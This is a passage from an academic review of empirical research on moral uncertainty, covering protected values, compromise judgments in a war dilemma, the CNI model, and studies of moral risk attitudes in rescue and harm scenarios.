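The experiment also tested only whether a wrongdoer's moral beliefs made an act less bad when the participant already thought the act was wrong. Rules for moral uncertainty often favor holding back from an act that one thinks is probably fine. Someone could consistently deny that moral conviction excuses a parent who hits a child and still think that a parent with doubts about hitting should refrain. Participants had no chance to express that second opinion, which gives moral doubt a role in guiding action.

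Whether people blame someone for a choice can also differ from whether they would have advised it. The defenders of the rules replied to Harman that one may think a person acted reasonably given her beliefs and still blame her. An experimenter who wants to know whether people think moral doubt should guide action would do better to describe someone who is undecided and ask what she should do next. Even then, the answers might not predict how people behave. Theisen points out that people have to make choices while morally unsure, whether or not they think some ways of choosing are better than others.

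## Following one moral view or balancing several

A person who is morally unsure might act only on the view she finds most likely. She would then be following My Favorite Theory out of habit, even if she had never heard of it. The one-view account claims that most people do this. According to the balancing account, people also give weight to views they think are probably false, and give them more weight when more is at stake.

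Suppose the $100 donor learns that the animal charity helps ten times as many animals as she thought. If she follows one view, the news doesn't change her gift, because she still thinks it most likely that only humans matter. If she balances several views, she may well move money to the animal charity.

The evidence on whether people follow one moral view or balance several is indirect. Most of it comes from studies of moral choices rather than gambles, but participants in these studies didn't report how likely they thought each moral view was. Psychologists have studied which trades people refuse to make, which compromises they choose, and how their answers to dilemmas vary.

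### Values people say they will never trade

Some people say that no benefit could justify cutting down an old-growth forest. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) defined protected values as those that people refuse to trade off against other values, particularly economic ones. They proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions. If so, people who hold them should show *quantity insensitivity*, treating the destruction of a small forest as just as bad as the destruction of a large one.

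The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied a similar idea, "sacred values", which a community treats as beyond comparison with money or other everyday goods. According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, proposals to trade such values for money provoked moral outrage in participants, as well as "moral cleansing", acts that reaffirm their moral standing. Someone who responds this way seems to be acting on one view and ignoring whatever counts against it.

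In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner tested how firm the refusals are. In interviews, they asked 50 students whether each of 13 actions was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits, and the students said yes in 57 percent of cases. The figure was 28 percent for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill many dolphins, and 90 percent for a company dumping its trash in a river. The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. The students could do this in about half of the cases, but withdrew only about 10 percent of their refusals.

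In a later experiment, other participants tried to think of counterexamples to 51 of their protected values and gave up 17 of them. Values they weren't asked to reconsider hardly changed. When a questionnaire offered more detailed answers, participants said in 38 percent of cases that they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable, and in 28 percent that it was wrong as a general rule but allowed exceptions. Baron and Leshner also found that people expressed fewer protected values when the harm was smaller or less likely. Some people who say "never" apparently mean that they haven't thought of a good enough reason yet, but in most cases people kept refusing after they had looked for one.

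The evidence that people ignore quantities is weaker. In a typical question, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Participants state the largest number of downstream extinctions they would accept. People with a protected value for fish species tend to give lower numbers, which researchers have taken as a sign that they care less about quantity. But someone who would accept three extinctions and not four is paying attention to quantity, while treating extinctions she causes as much worse than extinctions she allows. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found only a weak tendency for people with protected values to ignore the number of harmful acts.

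Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, showed that the result depends on how researchers ask the question. Half of their 74 students answered the standard question. The other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions about whether they would open the dam if doing so killed 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18. Students who held more protected values accepted less harm when asked the standard question (a correlation of −0.57), but accepted more harm to prevent a greater loss when asked the yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.38).

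Bartels and Medin suggest that the standard question focuses people on whether to cause any harm at all, while the list implies that some trade is acceptable and focuses them on the net benefit. They compare this to selling an heirloom. The owner may be reluctant to sell it at any price, but if she decides to sell, her respect for it may lead her to hold out for the best price. On this explanation, students with protected values cared more than others about how many species survived, at least once they had accepted that some would die.

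Wording doesn't always have this much influence. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that describing the same choice in different terms (framing) had no effect on people with strong protected values but strongly affected people with few. They also found that protected values were associated more often with a felt duty to act than with a prohibition, which counts against the idea that such values are mainly rules against doing harm.

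When two protected values conflict, a person can't honor both, and people seem to handle this much like any other conflict. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being the US president and having to cut one of two programs, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. The table compares conflicts between two protected values with conflicts between two ordinary ones. Participants could choose several answers or none.

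| Answer | Both values protected | Neither value protected |
|---|---|---|
| One program should have priority | 53% | 57% |
| Cut some from both | 35% | 45% |
| It would be wrong to cut one to spare the other | 34% | 15% |
| Choices like this can always be avoided | 23% | 12% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. People were willing to cut both values in about a third of the conflicts between values they had just called untouchable. They were also more inclined to think that such conflicts needn't arise, which may be how people hold several absolute values at once.

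Even a completely firm refusal wouldn't show that someone follows My Favorite Theory. She may be certain that destroying the forest is wrong, and so have no moral uncertainty. Or she may have doubts but regard the destruction as infinitely bad if it is wrong. The expected-value rule would then also require her to refuse, for the same reason that it gave Doug trouble over his lie. To find a follower of My Favorite Theory, a researcher would need someone who is, say, 60 percent confident in one view and still ignores the others when deciding how to act. The studies of protected values didn't measure how confident people were.

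### Compromises in a war dilemma

Most moral dilemmas in psychology experiments make people choose between two extremes. In a trolley problem, for instance, they can only push the bystander or not. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, designed a dilemma with options in between.

Participants said what they felt was morally right in a scenario where two countries have been at war for years and country A is certain to win. Country A can keep fighting country B's army, which will kill many soldiers, or bomb B's civilians, which will make B surrender sooner. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A doesn't bomb, and almost none will die if it kills 4 million civilians. A can also kill fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

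The 1,745 participants, all American adults, each judged 21 scenarios in which one civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen scenarios included intermediate options and six offered only the extremes. Participants judged the full set twice. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were draftees. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

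Seventy-one percent of participants compromised at least once by choosing an intermediate option. Of those who compromised in a given round, 85 percent did so three times or more, so these choices were not accidental. Another 367 people (21 percent) gave the same extreme answer in every scenario of both rounds, as the one-view account would predict. The remaining 8 percent never compromised but switched between the extremes.

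Participants sacrificed more civilians when each death saved more soldiers. Even in the six scenarios without a middle option, the share choosing to kill all the civilians rose with the number of soldiers saved. Participants were more willing to sacrifice civilians if the civilians had supported the war, and less willing if the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues then checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another. Suppose a participant faces the version above and chooses to kill all 4 million civilians to save all 6 million soldiers. Later she faces a version with 2 million civilians and 7 million soldiers at risk, and she chooses to spare the civilians and let the soldiers die. She has now contradicted herself:

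- When she saved 6 million soldiers, she could have saved 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers instead. She must think that saving 6 million soldiers is better than that, and so better than saving 2 million civilians alone.
- When she saved 2 million civilians, she could have saved 7 million soldiers instead. She must think that saving 2 million civilians is better than that, and so better than saving 6 million soldiers.

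In economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of choices. A participant could violate it up to 152 times in the 21 scenarios. The table gives results for the round in which neither group had been willing. The "mixed" answers come from simulated participants, each built by randomly drawing a real person's answer separately for each scenario.

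| Whose answers | No contradictions | Median number of contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Mixed from different participants | about 0% | 45 |
| Chosen at random | about 0% | 61 |

Most people who compromised therefore did so consistently. If they had landed in the middle only because they wavered between two extreme views, they would have contradicted themselves far more often.

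#### How the compromises compare with the rules

Guzmán and colleagues found a formula that fits the average answers well. With one parameter rounded, the rightness of an outcome is √(α*c*) + √((1 − α)*s*), where *c* is the number of civilians who survive, *s* is the number of soldiers who survive, and α is the weight given to civilians. The estimate of α was 0.61 when neither group had been willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Because of the square roots, each additional million survivors in a group adds less than the million before, so saving some of each group usually scores best.

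In its simplest form, the expected-value rule does not predict such compromises. Suppose a participant divides her credence between a view that counts all lives equally and a view that objects to each civilian death. If both views treat the tenth death as just as bad as the first, each additional civilian sacrificed changes the weighted total by the same amount. The best option is then to sacrifice either none or all of the civilians (unless every option ties), just as the donor's best gift was all or nothing. Followers of this rule would spare every civilian until the number of soldiers saved per death passed some threshold, and then sacrifice them all. The rule predicts compromises only if additional lives matter less and less on at least one of the views, or if people dislike moral risk.

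Proportional splitting doesn't fit well either. Someone who divided the outcome by her credences would save the same share of the soldiers in every scenario, but according to the fitted formula, the share rises from about 56 percent when each civilian death saves two soldiers to about 82 percent when it saves seven. This looks like sensitivity to stakes, and it also counts against the one-view account if participants were dividing their credence between two views.

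#### Greene's reply

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as a refutation of the psychologist Joshua Greene. In Greene's dual-process theory, an emotional alarm makes us averse to harming innocent people, while we use slower reasoning to add up the lives saved. In 2012, he and Fiery Cushman had suggested that people can't weigh this alarm against other considerations, which would rule out compromise. They called the idea speculative and asked for a test.

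Greene replied in 2023 that the dual-process theory does not rule out compromise judgments. He pointed to a later version of the theory, in which the mind combines aversive emotions with an assessment of the consequences. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that the research behind this version tested only extreme options, and that the theory does not explain why a long series of compromises should be consistent. In their view, people must have a mental system that scores the available outcomes and picks the best one.

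Guzmán and colleagues are right that an alarm nobody can weigh against anything doesn't fit the data, but their consistency test is easier to pass than they suggest. They write that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, and that conscious reasoning couldn't either, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. Yet someone who always saved half the soldiers and half the civilians would pass (apart from rounding) without having to remember anything, because *c* × *s* is largest at the halfway point in every scenario. Someone who always saved 70 percent of the soldiers and 30 percent of the civilians would pass for a similar reason. The average answers changed with the number of soldiers saved, so not everyone followed a rule like this. But consistency alone doesn't show whether a particular person weighed the two sides or used a simple rule for splitting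 the difference.

### Which compromises people prefer

If people do balance several moral views, a further question is what they consider a good compromise. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared two ways of combining the interests of different groups. One picks the proposal with the highest sum of benefits across the groups, and the other picks the proposal with the highest product.

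In one of their scenarios, a health department is considering proposals that would make medical visits cheaper for three groups of equal size. Two of the proposals are:

| Proposal | Savings per visit for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Even | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding favors the uneven proposal, while multiplying favors the even one because a tiny number for any group makes the whole product small.

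Moore and colleagues generated thousands of such scenarios by computer and selected those in which the two methods disagreed. Such disagreements were rare when every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 (162 of 19,657 scenarios), but occurred in about 17 percent of scenarios when the benefits could be anything from 1 to 101. Participants, some with the help of charts, chose the "best compromise" from three proposals and strongly preferred those with the highest product. Moore and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4 and other language models, whose preferences differed from people's in important ways.

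Among the rules for moral uncertainty, adding corresponds to the expected-value rule and multiplying to Nash's bargaining solution. But the study doesn't show that people prefer bargaining among their moral views to maximizing expected choiceworthiness, because the groups in the study are made up of people, who may have a claim to a fair share. A donor who ignores a moral view in which she has 30 percent credence may be making a mistake, but she isn't treating the view unfairly. Participants might care about fairness between groups and still be happy to let one moral view dominate when enough is at stake according to that view. The word "compromise" in the question may also have led participants to think that everyone should get something.

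In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used dilemmas closer to a single person's moral conflict. They took 307 dilemmas, based on film plots or situations an AI system might face, and added two options to each original pair. One was a compromise that preserved an important aim from each side. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the dilemma had left out. Human writers wrote the new options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the rest. Five people judged each dilemma.

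| Who chose | Who wrote the new options | Compromise | Reframed option | Either original option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 34.8% | 25.6% | 39.6% |
| People | GPT-5 | 37.8% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| 15 language models | People | 25.9% | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| 15 language models | GPT-5 | 52.1% | 29.9% | 18.0% |

People chose the compromise more often than any other option, and who had written it made little difference to their choices. The language models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were twice as likely to choose one of the new options when GPT-5 had written them. The models may prefer model-written text, but people and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas may explain part of the gap.

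The study shows how much a forced choice between two options can hide about what people prefer, since about 60 percent of choices went to options that the original dilemmas didn't include. It is weaker evidence that people hedge, because the writers had to come up with compromises that were realistic and ethically defensible, and some of these may have been better plans. A person who was sure that only one side of the dilemma mattered could still prefer a plan that achieved most of what she wanted with fewer drawbacks. In dilemmas about safety and security, people rarely chose either of the new options.

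### Why choosing the middle doesn't prove hedging

People can choose a middle option without giving any weight to views they think are probably false.

For one thing, participants may have a settled view that is itself mixed. A participant in the war dilemma might be certain that soldiers and civilians both matter, and that a civilian's life counts for somewhat more. She would consistently choose compromises and respond to the number of soldiers saved. Her choices would look like those of someone torn between two theories, although she would find the dilemma hard only because people have to die. She would also be following My Favorite Theory, because the view she finds most likely recommends a compromise.

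Averages can also make people look as if they compromised when they didn't. If 70 donors out of 100 give everything to the human charity and 30 give everything to the animal charity, the average gift is split $70/$30 even though nobody split anything. Guzmán and colleagues avoid this problem when they count the individuals who compromised, but not when they fit their formula, because the average answers they used include those of the 367 people who never moved from one extreme.

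People's choices also depend on which other options are available. Suppose you are choosing between a 40 percent chance of winning $25 and a 30 percent chance of winning $33. Adding a 40 percent chance of winning $22 should make no difference, since it is plainly worse than the first gamble. In practice, adding a decoy like this makes people more likely to choose the first gamble. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*.

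Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, found the same effect in moral choices. In one experiment, they turned gambles like these into rescue plans after a natural disaster, keeping the probabilities and amounts. Each participant saw the same two serious options with different decoys, and some changed their choice depending on the decoy, in nearly the same pattern as for gambles. The effect also appeared in other scenarios, including some that described the options without numbers. Its strength varied, partly because people disagreed about which features of an option were better, so an option that was clearly inferior for one person wasn't a decoy for another.

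Adding a bad rescue plan to a list of options presumably doesn't change a person's credences in moral theories. If it changes her choice, that choice depends partly on the list. Hao and Lewis used decoys that were worse than another option, which is different from testing whether an option becomes more attractive by being in the middle. Still, their results make it risky to infer from a choice among several options that someone is compromising between moral views. Choi and colleagues mention another example, a 2013 experiment by Ezio Di Nucci in which people became much less willing to divert a trolley toward one person after considering sacrificing themselves instead.

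Menu effects are unlikely to fully explain participants' choices in the war dilemma. Participants chose to save more soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, which a preference for middle options would not explain, and the same trend appeared when there was no middle option. Many people therefore probably gave weight to both soldiers and civilians, but they could have done so out of moral doubt or from a settled view that both groups count.

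### What models of consequences and norms can measure

Some psychologists use statistical models to infer what influences people's answers to moral dilemmas. The most widely used is the CNI model, which Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017. It estimates how often people respond to consequences (C), how often they respond to moral norms (N), and how strongly they prefer inaction when neither determines their answer (I).

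Researchers need four kinds of dilemma to estimate these numbers. In some, acting does more good than harm, and in others more harm than good. In some, a norm forbids the action, and in others it requires the participant to step in. The model assumes that a participant goes through the following steps:

1. With probability C, she chooses whatever has the better consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, she does what the norm requires.
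3. If neither happens, she does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

When killing one person would save several, the consequences favor acting but a norm forbids it. If C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6, the probability of acting is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.44.

A person's C in this model measures neither her credence in consequentialism nor the importance she gives to consequences. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30 percent chance that only consequences matter, while Ben is certain that consequences matter but thinks rules usually matter more. They might choose the option with better consequences equally often, and the model would then give them the same C. A good argument for consequentialism might change Ana's choices by raising her credence in it. Ben isn't unsure, so an argument couldn't affect him in that way, although he might still change his mind. Giving them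 more dilemmas of the same four kinds wouldn't reveal this difference, because the model has no parameter for how likely a person thinks a moral view is.

The model also can't show whether people weigh consequences against norms within a single decision, because in the model each answer comes from just one of consequences, norms or the preference about acting. A person who acted on a different view each day could produce the same estimates as someone who weighed both views every time.

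People's own reports suggest that they can consider both rules and consequences when making a moral decision. In *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) asked participants how far they had relied on each in a particular dilemma. The answers varied independently, so relying more on rules did not mean relying less on consequences. People don't always know how they made a decision, however, so these reports may be inaccurate.

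Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, address two other problems with the CNI model. The model uses the same value of C for all four kinds of dilemma, even though acting might save five lives in one and spare people mild discomfort in another. In earlier work, they had found that a model with separate values of C and N for different kinds of dilemma fits the data better. Letting C vary in this way captures some sensitivity to stakes, but it still doesn't show what causes any change in C.

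The CNI model also has no option for people who can't decide. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer had already let people skip a dilemma, but only if they were responding to neither consequences nor norms. Someone torn over a moral question usually feels the pull of both. Their new Conflict model therefore lets people opt out when they are drawn toward both answers at once, and they found evidence in favor of this change. The new model is closer to how moral doubt feels, but Ben could be as conflicted as Ana, since being sure that two things matter doesn't make it easy to choose between them.

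### Measuring credence and stakes separately

To find out whether people follow one view or balance several, a researcher would have to measure their credences and then vary the stakes without changing them. In the donor example, the donor switches to the animal charity when her credence in the animals-too view reaches 0.5 under My Favorite Theory, or 0.25 under the expected-value rule. If the animal charity were worth *V* instead of 400 on that view, the first threshold would stay at 0.5 and the second would become 100/*V*.

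The table shows how much of the $100 would go to the animal charity under each rule, at two levels of credence and two levels of stakes.

| Credence in animals-too view | Value of animal charity on that view | My Favorite Theory | Expected-value rule | Proportional splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| 0.3 | 400 | $0 | $100 | $30 |
| 0.6 | 150 | $100 | $0 | $60 |
| 0.6 | 400 | $100 | $100 | $60 |

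My Favorite Theory and the expected-value rule give different results in the second and third rows, and the difference reverses from one row to the other. A donor with a general fondness for animals might give them the full $100 in both rows, but none of the three rules leads to that pattern. A researcher who set the value at 200 would learn very little, because My Favorite Theory and the expected-value rule would then both switch at 0.5.

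In a real experiment, the researcher couldn't tell people what a charity is worth on a moral view. She could ask them to suppose that animals matter, and then ask how many hens they would have to help to do as much good as helping one person. This would give her each participant's own *V*. She could then vary the number of hens the charity helps, which changes the stakes on the animals-too view but not on the humans-only view. To change credences, she could show people arguments about whether animals matter, and then repeat the question about hens to check that the arguments hadn't also changed how much people think animals would matter if they matter at all.

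Someone with a settled mixed view would respond to the number of hens but report no real doubt about whether animals matter. So besides varying the stakes, a researcher needs to check whether people who are less sure of a view give it less weight, and whether their gifts change when their confidence in it changes.

The design can't distinguish followers of My Favorite Theory from people who compare moral views in the way Lockhart proposed, treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on each view. Both groups will switch at a credence of 0.5. The researcher could tell them apart by adding a charity that gets 80 percent of the way from the worst option to the best on both views. A donor with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 who used Lockhart's method would choose the new charity, since it scores 0.8 against 0.7 for the human charity. If she followed My Favorite Theory, she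 would still give everything to the human charity.

One experiment with real money varied the chance that people's choices would have consequences, without changing the moral act itself. In *Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022), Chen and Schonger asked people how much of a sum they would give to an aid organization. Participants sealed their decisions in envelopes, knowing the probability that the experimenters would shred theirs unopened. If an envelope was shredded, the decision inside didn't affect how the money was split.

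Suppose a person chooses a gift, and π is the probability that her choice takes effect. If she cares only about consequences, she maximizes π times their value, so π doesn't affect her best gift. A person who cares only about doing her duty ignores π. Someone who cares about both maximizes π × consequences + duty. Duty matters relatively more to her as π falls, so only a person with mixed motives should change her gift when π changes.

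Participants changed how much they gave as the decision became more hypothetical, giving 50 percent more in the laboratory and 33 percent more in an online version. This is good evidence that people combine motives, and it doesn't rely on people being able to describe how they decide. But giving meant they could lose their own money, so they may have been balancing a duty to give against self-interest instead of against another moral view. Chen and Schonger didn't measure how confident participants were in different moral views, so their results don't show what people do when they are unsure which view is right.

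A project that Theisen and Germar planned with the psychologist Joachim Funke would have come closer. The summary of *Ethical decision-making under empirical and moral uncertainty* (2020) describes an online study with 200 undergraduates. The three researchers proposed that the expected-value rule can predict how people judge an action, and planned to compare the effects of moral uncertainty with those of uncertainty about facts.

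The project doesn't seem to have produced any published results. It is not among the three papers in Theisen's 2024 thesis, which says that descriptive models of choice under moral uncertainty are still largely missing. No published experiment appears to have measured people's credences in moral views and varied the stakes independently, so there is still no direct test of whether people follow My Favorite Theory or the expected-value rule.

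## Risk attitudes when other people's lives are at stake

People can weigh several moral views without maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Under that rule, the $100 donor gives everything to the animal charity, even though she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her gift will do no good. Many people would hesitate at those odds. They turn down favorable bets with their own money, and they may be just as cautious about moral uncertainty.

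To test this idea, we first need to know how people treat risk when other people's lives are at stake. Most studies of this look at empirical uncertainty, where participants are sure that saving lives is good but don't know whether a rescue will work.

### Sure rescues and risky ones

In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo imagines a captain who reaches a remote island in a storm and finds 50 people waiting. The captain can attempt a risky rescue, with a 90 percent chance of saving all 50 and a 10 percent chance of saving nobody, or a sure rescue that saves exactly 45, with a lottery to pick the five who die.

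Both rescues save 45 people on average, and each islander has a 90 percent chance of survival either way. The difference is that in the risky rescue they all live or all die together. Yeo defines three moral attitudes to risk by what the captain may do:

- Under moral risk aversion, the captain must choose the sure rescue.
- Under moral risk neutrality, the captain may choose either.
- Under moral risk seeking, the captain must choose the risky rescue, so the sure one is forbidden.

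There are arguments for caution, risk-taking and neutrality. A captain who doesn't know how the islanders feel about risk should perhaps choose the sure rescue, either to err on the side of caution or out of a duty to guard against the worst outcome, in which all 50 die. Solidarity might be a reason to choose the risky rescue, which gives everyone a chance together and abandons nobody. If the captain should maximize expected value and every life adds the same amount, the captain should be neutral about risk.

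Most experiments on risk to lives ask which option people prefer. Yeo objects that a squeamish person may prefer not to do what she thinks she must. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) pooled studies that used the CNI model and found that answers do vary with the question. People asked what they would do, rather than what was acceptable, responded less to moral norms (a correlation of −0.15) and leaned more toward inaction (0.215).

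Some moral questions also allow the same answer to reflect different moral views. A participant who is very confident that the captain "should" attempt the risky rescue may think it is required, or only that it is allowed. A participant with middling confidence may be torn between the cautious rescue and the risky one, or quite sure that both are fine. Asking which rescue is "morally better" doesn't help, because a captain may be free to choose the less good one.

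### Yeo's experiments

Yeo recruited 400 people online. Half read about the island rescue and half about a factory accident, in which a bystander can disperse toxic gas among 50 people or concentrate it on some of them. In one version of each case, the risky option had a 90 percent chance of saving all 50, and the sure option saved 45. In the other version, the chance was 10 percent and the sure option saved five. Each participant read one version and said whether they had to choose the risky option, had to choose the sure one, or could choose either.

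Another 400 people read cases about a single life. In one, a bystander finds a poisoned stranger and has two antidotes. The risky antidote has a 90 percent chance of giving the stranger ten more years and otherwise does nothing, while the sure one gives nine years. In the other case, a bystander can't stop toxic gas from entering an office with one person in it, but can choose between two forms of the gas with the same odds and outcomes as the antidotes. Both cases also had a version in which the risky option had a 10 percent chance of giving ten years and the sure option gave one year.

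After excluding people who failed an attention check, Yeo had 201 usable answers from the first group and 189 from the second. A low p-value in the table's fourth column means that such an uneven spread of answers would be rare if the three attitudes were equally common. A low value in the last column would suggest that answers depended on whether the chance was 90 or 10 percent.

| Case | Usable answers | Spread of answers | p, equally common attitudes | p, same answers at 90% and 10% |
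|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island rescue | 98 | Risk aversion least common | 0.065 | 0.63 |
| Gas, 50 people | 103 | Risk aversion least common | 0.081 | 0.47 |
| Antidote, one person | 97 | Close to even | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gas, one person | 92 | Risk neutrality most common | 0.001 | 0.33 |

People clearly disagreed. Moral risk aversion, which many philosophers favor, was the least common answer in both cases with 50 people, though those results are also compatible with an even three-way split. The one-person gas case was the only one in which one attitude, neutrality, clearly led.

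Yeo also suggests that risk aversion is more popular in the antidote case than in the island rescue, because the p-value for an even split is much higher. This is weak evidence, since p-values can differ a lot when the underlying shares differ only slightly, and Yeo reports no direct test comparing the two cases.

#### Do the probabilities matter?

With money, people's attitude to risk depends on the odds. In one experiment that Yeo describes, people avoided risk when a win was likely and sought it when a win was unlikely. They would pay only $63 on average for a 90 percent chance of $100, which is worth $90 in expectation, but they would pay $10 for a 5 percent chance of $100, which is worth $5. A common explanation is that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

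Yeo thinks we would have some reason to distrust moral judgments that changed with the odds in this way. Most arguments for a particular attitude to risk apply at any probability. For example, a captain who has a duty to guard against the worst outcome has that duty however likely the risky rescue is to succeed. The argument from solidarity may be an exception, since a 10 percent chance of saving everyone may be too small to justify the gamble. But people would then seek risk when success is likely, which is the opposite of what they do with money.

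Yeo found no sign of probability dependence in any of the four cases, and combining the four tests doesn't reveal any either (p is about 0.69). But because about half the recruits failed the attention check, the study could detect only large effects. With 98 people divided equally between two versions, a test like Yeo's has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 26 percentage points, such as risk-averse answers falling from 46 to 20 percent while risk-seeking answers rise by the same amount. Its chance of detecting a 10-point shift is less than 20 percent. With all 200 recruits, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an 18-point shift.

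Careless answers may be a bigger problem than the small sample. When half the recruits fail an attention check, some of those who pass probably weren't reading closely either. People who guess will spread their answers evenly over the three options, whatever the probabilities. Guessing could therefore explain both why participants disagreed so widely and why their answers didn't change with the probabilities. It can't explain the one-person gas case, where the answers were clearly uneven.

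Participants also couldn't say that they were unsure, so some of the apparent risk neutrality may have been moral uncertainty. Someone torn between the caution argument and the solidarity argument might have answered that either rescue was allowed, which Yeo counts as risk neutrality. Yeo finds the same ambiguity in confidence ratings.

### Raising a risk from 0 to 25 percent, or from 75 to 100

In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that people's moral judgments depended on probabilities. In their first experiment, 1,019 people read about someone considering a plan that involved both harm and rescue.

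In half the scenarios, the plan saves two people but adds 25 percentage points to the risk that a group of four bystanders will die. In the other half, it kills one bystander but takes 25 points off the risk that a group of eight will die. Every plan saves two lives on average for each life lost. The scenarios differed in how high the group's risk was before the 25-point change. Participants rated whether Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

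| Where the 25-point change falls | Raise the risk to four people to save two | Kill one person to lower the risk to eight |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0% and 25% | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| Between 25% and 50% | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Between 50% and 75% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Between 75% and 100% | −0.55 | 0.81 |

People objected more to raising the bystanders' risk when it was already high. Where the reduction in risk fell made no significant difference.

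The largest drop in approval comes when the bystanders' death becomes certain, so people might just be objecting to certain death. Ryazanov and colleagues say the trend remains without that last step, but they report identical statistics for the tests with and without it, which looks like a mistake. A later experiment is better evidence because it avoided certainty. It compared a plan that raised the risk of death from 5 to 50 percent with one that raised it from 50 to 95 percent, and participants again approved more of the first (0.71 against −0.56).

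The final level of risk seemed to matter more to people than the size of the increase. In an experiment with 329 people, those who read about the risk rising to 50 percent mostly approved, while those who read about it rising to 100 percent mostly disapproved. Whether the increase was 25 or 50 percentage points made no significant difference, even among participants who correctly recalled the starting risk.

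Ryazanov and colleagues then asked people to compare two plans that would each save the same two people. One plan raised the risk of death for a group of four from 0 to 85 percent, adding 3.4 expected deaths. The other raised the risk for a different group of four from 85 to 100 percent, adding 0.6. On average, people preferred the first plan. They had no clear preference when one plan raised the risk from 0 to 95 percent, adding 3.8 expected deaths, and the other raised it from 95 to 100 percent, adding 0.2. People who rated these last two plans separately had clearly favored the one that added 0.2.

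Ryazanov and colleagues treat the side-by-side answers as people's considered judgments. They suggest that people may have a stronger right against others making their death certain than against others raising their risk of death by a larger amount that still leaves them a chance of survival. This might explain the preference, but it implies accepting nearly three extra expected deaths to preserve a 15 percent chance of survival for one group. Comparing plans side by side doesn't always make people more thoughtful, and here it moved them further from maximizing expected value, perhaps only because it drew their attention to the figure "100%".

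In another set of seven studies, Ryazanov (2020, *Beyond Killing One to Save Five*) found that people's sensitivity to probabilities and to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost fits *threshold deontology*. On this view, rules against harming people hold until enough good is at stake.

The results on harm don't directly contradict Yeo's, because Yeo's options either only helped or only harmed people, whereas Harry always harms some people to save others. Ryazanov and colleagues also averaged confidence ratings, which don't show whether people thought an option was compulsory or merely allowed. Their samples were much larger, and about 85 percent of participants in the first experiment passed the attention check. Their results give good reason to think that probabilities matter when people impose risks on bystanders to save others. Yeo's results leave open whether the same is true of simple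 rescues.

Ryazanov and colleagues also tried a version about money, in which Harry could save a $5,000 investment by raising the risk of losing a $10,000 one. It made no difference whether the risk rose from 5 to 50 percent or from 50 to 95 percent. People may therefore treat risk to lives differently from risk to money, but the investments were Harry's own, so the versions also differed in who would bear the loss.

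### Wording and disbelief

The best-known experiment on risk to lives is the disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Under one program, "200 people will be saved". The alternative has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most participants (72 percent) chose the first program. When other participants read that "400 people will die" under the first program, only 22 percent chose it. People seemed to avoid risk when they thought about lives saved and to seek it when they thought about lives lost.

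According to Yeo, David Mandel argues that the two descriptions aren't equivalent to participants because people read such numbers as minimums. The first program is then better than the gamble on average if at least 200 people will be saved, but worse if at least 400 will die, so someone could switch between the programs without changing their attitude to risk. Mandel found that the effect disappeared when the descriptions said what would happen to everyone, or included the word "exactly". Yeo's cases stated both how many would survive and how many would die, so this ambiguity can't explain the answers. The original disease problem is also weak evidence about moral risk, since it asked people what they preferred.

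Participants may not believe even a complete description. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) gave 84 people 18 dilemmas about killing one person to save five. The dilemmas used "will" to describe the outcomes, and participants estimated how likely those outcomes were. Only 13.6 percent of the estimates gave the sacrifice a 100 percent chance of saving the five.

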